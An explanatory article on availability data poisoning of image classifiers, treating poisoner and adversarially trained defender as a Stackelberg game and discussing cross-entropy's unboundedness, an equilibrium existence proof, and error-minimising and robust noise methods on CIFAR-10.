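# Data poisoning against adversarial training as a min-max game, and the instability caused by cross-entropy loss

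## Data poisoning, adversarial training and cross-entropy loss

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data. One form is a game between a poisoner and a defender. The poisoner makes small changes to a set of training images so that a classifier trained on them fails on unaltered images. The defender trains the classifier, possibly with adversarial training, which reduces a model's sensitivity to small changes. The poisoner moves first, knowing that the defender will then fit a model to the altered data as well as possible. The best poison is therefore the solution of the game, and gradient methods can in principle compute it. In practice, the computation tends to break down when the poisoner measures success by cross-entropy, the loss function most commonly used to train classifiers, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and an algorithm that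 tries to maximise it has no point at which to stop.

### Availability poisoning

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, trucks and so on), 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Suppose the poisoner may change each of these values by at most 8. Researchers write this limit, the poison radius ε, as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a difference that people generally do not notice. The poisoner does not change the labels, so a picture of a cat is still labelled "cat".

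Changes this small can ruin a training set. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) altered all the CIFAR-10 training images within this limit and trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the result. It classified 19.93% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.77% for the same network trained on the originals and 10% for random guessing. They computed the changes using a ResNet-18, but other architectures trained on the altered images also did poorly. A DenseNet-121 reached 20.25% and a VGG-11 reached 29.00%.

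The pattern of the noise matters as much as its size. When Huang and colleagues added random noise within the same limit, drawn separately for each image, the network still learned well. Their error-minimising noise, which makes each training image very easy to fit, did impair learning. A common explanation is that the network learns the link between noise and label, which doesn't help on test images without that noise, and learns little about what the images show. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) connects this with shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to rely on superficial cues in the training data.

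Availability poisoning, also called a "delusive attack" or "generalization attack", lowers a model's accuracy on clean data in general. The treated images are called unlearnable examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes two better-known attacks with narrower aims. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs and leaves its general performance alone. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Attacks also differ in how the poison enters the training set. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) studies an attacker who can add a small number of points but cannot change the existing data, so the model still learns from all the clean data.

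Availability poisoning can be used for sabotage. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes early attacks on spam filters, in which researchers generated spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail too. That attack only added examples to the training set. Lu and colleagues consider altering the whole set less realistic as sabotage, because the attacker would first have to break into the defender's database.

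The other use is protection. People control their photographs until they post them, so they can add the noise first, and a company that scrapes the pictures without permission should then gain little from training on them. Huang and colleagues proposed unlearnable examples for this purpose and tried them on face recognition. It is doubtful how much protection they give outside the laboratory. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that existing methods protect less well when only part of the training set carries the noise, and an individual rarely controls more than a part. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey countermeasures that make the data learnable again, such as image compression, and find little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

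The mathematics is the same whether someone alters the data for sabotage or for privacy, but the meaning of "defender" varies. Huang and colleagues use it for the owner who adds the noise, while Lu and colleagues use it for the person who trains the model. The second usage suits the game because whoever alters the data is the poisoner, whatever the motive.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class. These raw scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

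p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

Cross-entropy scores these probabilities against the true label y. For a single image it is

L_ce = −ln p_y

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If p_y is 0.9, the loss is 0.105. At 0.1 it is 2.303, and at 0.000001 it is 13.8. The loss has a floor at zero, which it approaches as p_y approaches 1. It has no ceiling, since p_y can come as close to zero as the logits allow, and every further division by ten adds another 2.303. When the correct class is far behind, the loss is roughly the gap between the largest logit and the correct one. Doubling all the logits of such a model roughly doubles its loss on that image and changes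 none of its answers.

Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound. This seldom matters to someone training a classifier, because training minimizes the loss, but a poisoner tries to maximize it. With ten classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 has already misclassified the image (unless all ten classes tie exactly). Lowering that probability to 0.000001 multiplies the loss by six but doesn't reduce accuracy any further. In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) built an attack by computing the solution of the game directly, and they point out that cross-entropy gives such a computation no criterion for convergence because the loss is unbounded.

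### Adversarial training

The defender's main tool comes from a different problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly at test time, after training is over, so that a finished model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such inputs as one optimisation inside another:

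min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε_d in size

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, E for the average over the data and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy. With the current weights fixed, the inner maximisation searches for the change δ to the image that raises the loss most, within a limit ε_d called the defence radius. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that worst case. In practice, for each batch, the defender perturbs every image and trains on the perturbed versions with their original labels.

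The usual method for the inner step is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the update

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇_x L gives the direction in which the loss rises, and how steeply, for each colour value in the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves by the same amount α. Despite the method's name, the step goes up the gradient, because the aim is to increase the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that has moved more than ε_d from its starting point back to that limit. Liu and colleagues, for example, take ten steps, each a quarter of the defence radius ε_d. With ε_d at 4/255, each step is one unit on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour value pushed in the same direction every time reaches the limit after four steps and stays there for the other six.

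PGD also maximises cross-entropy, but it is stable because the weights stay fixed while it runs and the image cannot leave a small box, which limits how far the loss can rise. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. The poisoner's problem is harder because a poison raises the loss on clean images only through the weights that training produces, and those weights can vary much more than the pixels of an image inside its box.

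Adversarial training has its price. It is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a variant called TRADES that makes this second cost adjustable. Its loss has two parts:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

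where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for image x, and δ stays within the defence radius as before. The first part measures accuracy on the image as it stands. The second measures how far the output shifts when the image changes slightly, and the label plays no role in it. Liu and colleagues write this part with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two agree. An unperturbed image is thus already at the bottom of the second part, where the gradient is zero and PGD could not start. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the image first.

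The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. When Zhang and colleagues increased 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

Adversarial training was meant for attacks at test time, but it is also relevant to poisoning because a poison is a small perturbation of an image. A network that has to give the same answer everywhere in a small box around each training image cannot easily rely on noise that fits inside the box.

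### Bilevel problems and Stackelberg equilibrium

The poisoner can influence the defender's weights only by changing the training data. The poisoner therefore faces a bilevel optimisation problem, in which w is chosen to minimise l(w, θ) while θ must itself minimise a second function, h(w, θ). Here w describes the changes to the images, θ is the set of weights, h is the defender's training loss, and l is low when the trained model does badly on clean images. Evaluating a single candidate poison exactly would require training a network on it to completion.

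Game theorists call this structure a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to an action. The other, the follower, observes it and chooses a best response, which is the action with the highest payoff for the follower given what the leader has done. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond this way, and the follower's response to it. The textbook example is a firm that fixes its output before its competitor does. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) stresses that the leader must be unable to back out and that the follower must see the commitment before moving.

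A small example shows why the order of moves matters. In each cell the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader should play Top, which gives the leader more than Bottom in either column (3 against 2 in Left, and 1 against 0 in Right). The follower can work this out and plays Right, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits first to a single row, the follower still answers Top with Right, which gives the leader 1, but does better answering Bottom with Left, which gives the leader 2. Bottom followed by Left is therefore the Stackelberg equilibrium, even though Bottom gives the leader less than Top in either column. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional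 Utility Transfers* (2024) uses a game of the same pattern. The leader gains only if the commitment is binding, because once the follower has settled on Left, the leader would rather switch to Top and get 3.

When several responses are equally good for the follower, the definition needs a rule for ties. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) assumes that the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. This may be too optimistic for a poisoner, because many different sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well, and some may do much better on clean images than others.

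The poisoner is a leader in this sense. Huang and colleagues assume that owners cannot change their pictures again after releasing them, which makes the commitment binding. The defender "sees" the poison by training on it, and need not know that it is there. The defender minimises the training loss L_c on the poisoned data, while the poisoner wants the attack loss L_a on clean data to be high. Because the two losses refer to different data, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Lu and colleagues note that when both players share a single loss, the problem reduces to a max-min, in which the poisoner maximises what the defender minimises. If the defender uses adversarial training, L_c itself contains a further maximisation. Liu and colleagues proved that the game has an equilibrium even when the attack loss is cross-entropy, so the difficulty is in computing it.

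## The game between poisoner and defender, and why an equilibrium exists

### The two payoffs

Liu and colleagues give each player a quantity to minimise. Let S be the clean training set, and let w(x) be the change that the poison w makes to training image x, with no entry larger than ε in size. The defender's quantity is the average training loss on the poisoned images:

J_c(w, θ) = E_S[ L_c(θ, x + w(x), y) ]

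A perfect optimiser would find the weights θ with the lowest J_c. Real training usually stops at a local minimum, so Liu and colleagues allow a small slack η > 0. Every θ whose training loss is less than η above the lowest possible value counts as a near-best response:

BR_η(w) = { θ : J_c(w, θ) < (min over θ' of J_c(w, θ')) + η }

The poisoner wants a high loss on clean images, and not only on those in S. What matters is the whole population D from which both training and test images come. The poisoner's quantity is minus the expected clean loss, evaluated at the near-best response that suits the poisoner least:

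J_a(w) = sup over θ in BR_η(w) of −E_D[ L_a(θ, x, y) ]

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no value in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum when there is one.

Suppose the lowest possible training loss on some poisoned data set is 0.02 and η is 0.01. Any network with a training loss below 0.03 is a near-best response. If the clean losses of these networks range from 0.5 to 5, the poison's score J_a is −0.5. The networks with a clean loss of 5 don't improve the score, because the defender might end up with a network whose clean loss is 0.5. An equilibrium poison w* minimizes J_a. The poisoner does not know D exactly, so Liu and colleagues use the clean training images in its place when computing.

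When the follower has several optimal responses, the usual rule is that it picks the one best for the leader. Liu and colleagues use the opposite rule, under which the follower picks the one that harms the leader most. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) calls the usual rule optimistic and the opposite rule pessimistic. The pessimistic rule is more cautious for a poisoner, but harder mathematically.

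### Three nested optimisations

If the defender trains adversarially, only L_c changes. With the loss of Mądry and colleagues it becomes

L_adv(θ, x, y) = max over μ of L_ce(θ, x + μ, y), with no entry of μ larger than ε_d in size

Leaving out the slack, and supposing that each poison has a single best response θ*(w), the poisoner's problem is then:

maximise over w: E_D[ L_a(θ*(w), x, y) ]

where θ*(w) minimises over θ: E_S[ max over μ of L_ce(θ, x + w(x) + μ, y) ]

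The two inner searches, over μ and θ, are ordinary adversarial training on poisoned images. In the outer search, the poisoner adjusts w, and every adjustment changes the problem the defender has to solve. The slack adds one more maximisation, over the near-best responses.

The defender's search starts from the poisoned image because the defender doesn't have the original. With ε at 8/255 and ε_d at 4/255, the network can therefore train on images that differ from the originals by up to 12/255 per colour value. The attack loss contains no μ because the poisoner cares about the model's performance on unaltered images, not its robustness.

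The TRADES loss can be used in the same place, with the poisoned image x + w(x) replacing x in both of its terms. Liu and colleagues mostly use this version, with λ = 1, when they compute a poison against a defender who uses adversarial training.

### When "min-max" is literally right

In a strict min-max problem, one player minimises a function and the other maximises the same function, so the game is zero-sum. Adversarial training on its own is such a game. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) let the classifier choose its weights first and an adversary respond with perturbations, with the expected loss as the single payoff. They proved that the equilibrium weights solve Mądry and colleagues' optimisation problem.

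Poisoning becomes zero-sum only if both players care about the same loss on the same data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a way to treat it like that. Their attacker adds k poisoned points D_p to n clean points D_c and leaves the clean points alone. They first replace the test loss with the training loss on the clean points, which is reasonable for a large data set and a model that does not overfit. They then use the fact that the loss on a single point is never negative. Adding the losses on the poisoned points can only increase the total:

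total loss on D_c ≤ total loss on D_c and D_p together

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, state the same bound for averages. The average clean loss is at most (1 + k/n) times the average combined loss. With 3% poison and an average combined loss of 0.10, for example, the average clean loss cannot exceed 0.103. If the attacker now aims at the combined loss instead of the clean loss, both players share one function L:

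max over D_p of min over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

This is easier to solve with the max and min swapped. For any function, the max-min is at most the min-max, because the player who moves second has the advantage of seeing the other's choice. Swapping therefore gives an upper limit on the damage. It also simplifies the attacker's problem, because the most harmful poison against fixed weights is k copies of the permitted point with the highest loss.

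The limit is useful when the loss is convex in the weights. Any local minimum is then also a global one, and the swapped problem is convex too, so gradient descent can solve it. Steinhardt and colleagues alternate between finding the worst point for the current model and updating the model, and they use the points they find as an attack. They proved that the gap between the loss this attack causes and the upper limit shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows, so the order of moves hardly matters in the convex case.

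The result is a certificate for the defender, meaning an upper limit on the average loss. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, with a defender who knows the true centre of each class and discards points far from it. The limit stayed below 0.1 even with 30% poison. They warn that these certificates don't hold for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

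The bound is much less useful to an attacker. Although a low combined loss guarantees a low clean loss, the combined loss can be high even when the clean loss is low. Koh and colleagues explain that an attack can fail this way when the poisoned points are few and no model fits both them and the clean points. Training then fits the clean points but not the poisoned ones. The combined loss may be high only because of the poisoned points, while the model still works well on test data.

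They saw a related weakness on the Enron email dataset, where the unpoisoned spam filter had a test error of 3%. The basic min-max attack with 3% poison raised the error only to 10.0% against a defender who discards training points with a high loss. They then required each poisoned point to have a low loss under a set of bad weights chosen in advance, which draws the defender towards those weights. This raised the error to 23.7%.

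### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum attacks compared

Lu and colleagues compared the two formulations on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The attacker added poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. In the non-zero-sum version, the attacker maximised the loss on separate clean validation images, using total gradient descent ascent, a method that takes the defender's reaction into account. In the zero-sum version, both sides used the combined training loss. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

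| Model | No poison | Zero-sum attack | Non-zero-sum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 92.33 | 89.56 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 98.07 | 96.54 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 99.55 | 98.02 |

On the three-layer network, the non-zero-sum attack cut accuracy by 1.50 points. The zero-sum attack raised accuracy by 0.03 points on that network and by 0.42 points on the convolutional network. The 1.50-point loss is small, but the attacker controlled only a small part of the data, and the result varied by only about 0.02 points across three runs.

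Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, is a partial exception. When Lu and colleagues ran the min-max algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues on it, accuracy fell by 2.55 points, close to the 2.79-point drop from Lu and colleagues' own attack. The same algorithm was ineffective against both neural networks. These results fit the theory, but one convex model is weak evidence.

The order of moves also mattered. When Lu and colleagues let the defender move first, the damage to the three-layer network fell from 1.50 points to 1.06, and the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.47.

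If the poisoner alters every training image, as in availability poisoning, the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues no longer applies, because the combined loss includes no loss on clean images. The attack also no longer fails in its usual way, because the defender has no clean examples to learn from. Lu and colleagues consider the zero-sum version feasible here, and possibly the only practical option. They used it to alter every CIFAR-10 training image, and a ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 16.65% accuracy on clean test images, against 19.93% with the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues. The comparison is not quite fair because Lu and colleagues put no explicit limit on the size of their changes.

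Huang and colleagues chose their noise to minimize the training loss, whereas the zero-sum poisoner tries to keep that loss high, yet both poisons ruined the model. The loss on poisoned data is evidently a poor measure of the damage, which is a good reason to put the clean loss directly into the poisoner's payoff, as Liu and colleagues do.

Their game has the form of a min-max problem, with w minimising a supremum over θ, but θ ranges only over BR_η(w). Because this set changes with the poison, the minimum and supremum cannot be swapped, so proving that an equilibrium exists takes a different argument.

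### The existence proof

The theorem of Liu and colleagues has two assumptions. The first is that the weights lie in a compact set, for instance with each weight between −B and B for some fixed number B. For finite lists of numbers, a set is compact if it is bounded and closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. The second is that both losses are continuous in the image and in the weights, so that a small change in either never makes the loss jump. The possible poisons also form a compact set, a box with one dimension for every colour value in the training set, or 153.6 million dimensions for CIFAR-10.

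The theorem does not require convexity. Having the players move in sequence helps greatly. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for simultaneous games let the players choose probability distributions over strategies. They also note that a simultaneous game of this kind has no equilibrium when the classifier must be a single network with a fixed structure.

A continuous function on a compact set always reaches its minimum, so the proof would be complete if J_a were continuous. But J_a may not be continuous, because a tiny change in the poison can abruptly change which weights are optimal for the defender. Salas gives a small example of how this can leave the leader without a best move. The leader picks a number x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower's best choice is y = 0 when x is negative and y = 1 when x is positive.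 At x = 0 every y is equally good for the follower, and in the pessimistic version it picks y = 1. The leader's loss is therefore 0.1 at x = −0.1 and 0.001 at x = −0.001, but 1 at x = 0. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so no choice of x is best.

The slack η fixes this by removing the advantage of choosing x just beside the point where the follower's behaviour flips. With η = 0.01, the follower may respond to a negative x with any y for which |x|·y is below 0.01. At x = −0.001, this allows every y up to 1, so the leader's worst-case cost is 1.001. At x = −0.1, it allows only values of y below 0.1, so the worst case is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. No other x does better, so the leader now has a best move, x = −0.1.

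The proof for the poisoning game works in the same way, in four steps.

1. Let m(w) be the lowest training loss that the defender can reach on poison w. Because J_c is continuous and the weights lie in a compact set, this minimum exists and changes continuously with w. At least one near-best response therefore exists for every poison.

2. Take any near-best response θ to a poison w. Its training loss is strictly below m(w) + η, so there is a little room to spare. If w changes slightly, both J_c(w, θ) and m(w) change slightly, and for a small enough change θ stays below the limit. A near-best response to one poison is thus also a near-best response to all poisons close enough to it.

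3. Choose a θ in BR_η(w) whose payoff −E_D[L_a] is almost as high as the supremum J_a(w). By the previous step, θ remains available to the defender when the poison moves slightly. The supremum for a nearby poison is therefore at least almost as high as J_a(w). Mathematicians call such a function lower semicontinuous. It may jump up as one moves away from a point, but never down. In the example without slack the cost does jump down, from 1 at x = 0 to almost zero just to the left.

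4. A lower semicontinuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum. Some poison w* therefore has the lowest possible J_a, and w* together with any near-best response to it is an equilibrium.

The inequality in the definition of BR_η has to be strict. If the set also included weights whose training loss is exactly m(w) + η, a tiny change in the poison could push them over the limit and out of the set. If the poisoner's score at w depended on those weights, it would suddenly improve next to w, and the third step would fail. Near-optimal responses are also useful outside machine learning. *A Pessimistic Bilevel Stochastic Problem for Elastic Shape Optimization* (2021) uses them to make an engineering design problem solvable.

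The theorem also applies unchanged to adversarial training, because L_adv and the TRADES loss are continuous. Both involve the maximum of a continuous function over a box of fixed size, and this maximum changes continuously with the box's centre and the weights.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

At an equilibrium, the poisoner is guaranteed a minimum amount of damage. Any defender who gets within η of the lowest training loss on w* has an expected clean loss of at least −J_a(w*), and no other poison within the radius ε guarantees more. Several poisons may achieve this same guarantee.

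The theorem does not give the size of that value. It holds even for ε = 0, where the poisoner can change nothing, so experiments are needed to measure how much harm a poison can do within 8/255. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed network architecture, because a defender who trains a different one changes the game.

The guarantee is also hard to verify in practice, because it applies only if the network's training loss is within η of the global minimum, and nobody can check how close a trained network is to that minimum. The poisoner could choose a larger η, but then more networks count as near-best responses. Some of them may do well on clean images, so the guaranteed damage falls. If η is so large that every network qualifies, all poisons score the same.

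A model can also have a higher cross-entropy than another and still be more accurate. For example, a ten-class model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.000001 on a fifth of the images and 0.99 on the rest has an average cross-entropy of about 2.77 and an accuracy of 80%. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.09 on every image has an average cross-entropy of only about 2.41, but it gets every image wrong because some other class always has a higher probability. A poisoner who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first model.

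Liu and colleagues therefore also prove a version for accuracy itself. They start from the margin, which is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It is negative exactly when the model classifies the image correctly with no tie for the largest logit. The accuracy loss L_acc is −1 if the margin is negative and 0 otherwise, so the negative of its expected value is the fraction of clean images that the model classifies correctly. J_a then becomes the highest accuracy that any near-best response achieves, and the poisoner tries to minimize it.

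L_acc jumps whenever an image crosses from right to wrong, so it is not continuous, but the third step of the proof needs only lower semicontinuity. L_acc has this property because a network that classifies an image correctly with a strictly negative margin still does so after a small enough change in its weights. Accuracy can therefore be suddenly higher nearby, but not suddenly lower. It follows that there is an equilibrium poison in the strongest sense, one that minimises the best clean accuracy available to a near-optimal defender. However, L_acc is useless for finding this poison by gradient methods, because it is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is nearly always zero. A poisoner who wants to use gradients needs a smoother attack loss, and cross-entropy is the obvious candidate.

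### Cross-entropy inside and outside the box

The existence theorem applies to cross-entropy, even though the loss has no upper bound as a function of the logits, because the theorem restricts the weights to a compact set. Gao and colleagues showed that in ordinary feed-forward networks, the logits are bounded if the weights and pixel values are. If every logit lies between −Ω and Ω, the cross-entropy for K classes is at most ln K + 2Ω. With ten classes and logits between −10 and 10, for example, no image can have a loss above about 22.3. Under these restrictions, cross-entropy is bounded and continuous, so the game has an equilibrium.

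The bound depends heavily on the size of the box. In a plain ten-layer network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2^10, or 1,024. A box that seems small for the weights can therefore allow enormous losses. The theorem does not specify how large the box should be, because the proof works for any finite B.

If the weights are not confined to a box, cross-entropy can leave the optimistic version of the game without a solution. Suppose a network classifies every poisoned training image correctly but misclassifies at least one clean image. Multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by a growing factor scales up all the logits in proportion. The training loss then falls towards zero, as the defender wants. The loss on the misclassified clean image grows without limit, and so does the average clean loss, as the poisoner wants. Both players'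 objectives keep improving as the factor grows, so no set of weights is best. A box prevents this by limiting how large the weights can get.

The pessimistic payoff J_a gives some protection because it scores a poison by the near-best network with the lowest clean loss, so the poisoner gains nothing by inflating a different network. But the algorithm that Liu and colleagues use does not search through all near-best responses. It adjusts the weights of a single network to fit the poisoned data and raise the clean loss at the same time, which amounts to the optimistic version. The network that generates the poison keeps it within bounds by passing its output through a function that cannot exceed ε, but the published algorithm has no corresponding step that returns the classifier's weights to a box.

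## How adversarial training weakens a poison, and how the poisoner answers

### Undoing the poison

If the defence radius ε_d is at least as large as the poison radius ε, the clean original lies inside the area that the defender searches around each poisoned image x + w(x). The search may then choose μ = −w(x), which removes the poison exactly. A maximum is at least as large as the value at any permitted point. For every set of weights θ, therefore,

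max over μ of L(θ, x + w(x) + μ, y) ≥ L(θ, x + w(x) − w(x), y) = L(θ, x, y)

The defender doesn't have to know w(x), or even that the data contain a poison. The average adversarial loss on the poisoned training images is an upper bound on the average ordinary loss on the clean ones, so reducing the adversarial loss lowers this bound.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved the corresponding bound for the whole population of images. They describe the poisoner's limit with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Two populations are within ε of each other if one can be turned into the other by moving each image by at most ε and leaving its label alone. The distance is the same in both directions, so if the poisoned population is within ε of the original, the original is within ε of the poisoned one. This gives

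expected clean loss ≤ highest expected loss of any population within ε of the poisoned one = expected adversarial loss on the poisoned one

The equality holds because the worst such population is the one in which every image has moved to its own worst position.

The bound is useful only if the defender makes the adversarial loss small. A ten-class network that assigns every class a probability of 0.1 for every image is no better than guessing, and its adversarial loss is 2.303 on any data. Even a fairly low loss gives a loose guarantee. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, because the correct class cannot have more than half of the probability. With an expected adversarial loss of 0.3, the model could therefore still misclassify up to 43% of clean images.

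Two more things weaken the bound in practice. The defender trains on a finite set of images, and a low loss on those images may not carry over to new ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on this generalisation. PGD may also miss the true maximum, in which case the loss the defender computes is too low and may not limit the clean loss. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training methods for better guarantees.

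If the defence radius ε_d is smaller than the poison radius ε, the original image may lie outside the search area and the bound fails. A larger ε_d keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. In experiments, a smaller defence radius than the theory requires is often enough. Tao and colleagues tested five poisons on CIFAR-10 with a poison radius of 0.5, measured as the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. The best defence radius was about 0.4 for two poisons and 0.25 for two others. For the fifth, a random pattern shared by all images of a class, a radius of about 0.1 was enough to remove much of the damage.

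However, the search for the worst case is essential. When Tao and colleagues replaced it with random noise of the same size, the defence recovered little accuracy against most of the poisons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so random noise almost never points in the direction opposite to the poison. A search that raises the loss tends to go in that direction if the poison was made to lower the loss.

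### A small model of the defence

Tao and colleagues also analysed a simple artificial problem to show how adversarial training changes the classifier. The label y is either +1 or −1. Each example has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean ηy, where η is small. Each feature varies around its mean with standard deviation σ.

With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 30,000, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but all 30,000 together help a lot, and the best classifier for the clean data is right 97.7% of the time. A poisoner with a radius of 0.02 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.01y to −0.01y. The best classifier for the poisoned data then uses the weak features with the wrong sign, and is right only 15.9% of the time on clean data.

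With a defence radius of 0.02, the defender's search can also reverse any of the weak features. The best linear classifier under adversarial training therefore relies on the strong feature alone, which is right 84.1% of the time on clean data. The defender recovers most but not all of the lost accuracy, because the weak features were useful before the poisoner changed them. Adversarial training on clean data would also have given them no weight.

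### Error-minimising noise

The error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues comes from a min-min problem:

min over θ of E_S[ min over w(x) of L(θ, x + w(x), y) ], with no entry of w(x) larger than ε

Here θ is a source network that the poisoner trains to produce the noise, not the defender's network. The poisoner alternates between two steps. One uses PGD to descend the gradient instead of ascending it, which finds noise that lowers the current network's loss on each image. The other updates the network on the noisy images. Once the network is trained, the poisoner uses it to compute the final noise for every image. The intuition is that a network can learn little from an image whose loss is already close to zero.

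Adversarial training weakens the poison because its inner search raises the loss that the noise has lowered. The training-loss curves in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) show that the noise reduces the loss much less under adversarial training than under ordinary training. As the defence radius grows, the curve for the poisoned images eventually coincides with the curve for clean images. With a defence radius of 4/255, half the poison radius, the defender's accuracy was within a percentage point of what the same training achieves on clean data.

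The radius argument guarantees a benefit only from 8/255 upwards, so something else must help the defender at 4/255. A likely reason is that the poisoner chose the noise to make the loss low at x + w(x) without controlling the loss at nearby points, so a small move away may be enough to raise it again.

### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues concluded that the poisoner should minimise the loss that an adversarially training defender will actually see. Their robust error-minimising noise (REM) puts the defender's search inside the poisoner's:

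min over θ of E_S[ min over w(x) of max over μ of L(θ, x + w(x) + μ, y) ]

The noise w(x) stays within the poison radius, and μ stays within the defence radius that the poisoner expects. Good noise in this sense places the image where the loss is low throughout a box around it.

The poisoner has to choose a poison radius larger than the expected defence radius. Otherwise, the defender can cancel any noise by choosing μ = −w(x), so the inner maximum is never below L(θ, x, y), and no noise can make the image easier than the clean original. With a poison radius of 8/255 and a defence radius of 4/255, the defender can cancel at most half of a full-sized change.

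Noise from this objective was still fragile, because defenders usually flip and crop their training images at random. Fu and colleagues therefore average over such transformations t, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

min over θ of E_S[ min over w(x) of E_t[ max over μ of L(θ, t(x + w(x)) + μ, y) ] ]

For CIFAR-10, the transformation t flips the image at random, pads it by four pixels on each side and crops it back to 32 by 32.

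1. Take a batch of 128 images and give each some initial noise.
2. Draw five random transformations and apply each to the noisy images. For each result, run ten steps of PGD up the gradient to find the defender's worst-case μ.
3. Hold the five values of μ fixed and compute how the loss changes with the noise in each case. Average the five gradients, move the noise one step down, and bring any entry that exceeds the poison radius back to the limit.
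4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise has moved ten times.
5. Draw one more transformation, find a new μ for it, and update the source network to lower the loss on the result.

The poisoner runs 5,000 such rounds, then uses the trained network to compute the final noise in the same way. Step 3 is approximate because the algorithm treats μ as a constant, although μ actually changes with the noise. It does this because the inner maximum has no formula that software could differentiate.

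One round of PGD inside PGD requires 561 gradient computations, compared with 11 for ordinary error-minimising noise with the same number of noise steps. Fu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 running times that differ by about the same factor, 22.6 hours against 0.4 hours.

Without the averaging, a defender who used adversarial training reached about the same accuracy as with clean data. Against ordinary training, though, the poison made without averaging was sometimes more harmful.

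The poisoner also has to guess the radius the defender will train with. Noise designed for a radius of 1/255 did little against a defender who trained at 4/255, while noise designed for 4/255 did somewhat less damage to a defender who did not use adversarial training. Fu and colleagues found that half the poison radius was the most reliable guess. They offer no theory of why REM works.

### Random noise in place of the worst case

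In REM, the poisoner uses the worst-case perturbation μ to update both the noise and the source network. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, removed it from one place at a time. Removing it from the network updates raised the defender's accuracy from 47% to 88%, so the poison no longer worked. Removing it from the noise updates made the poison stronger than the original, lowering the defender's accuracy to 38%, and cut the computing time from 22 hours to 6.

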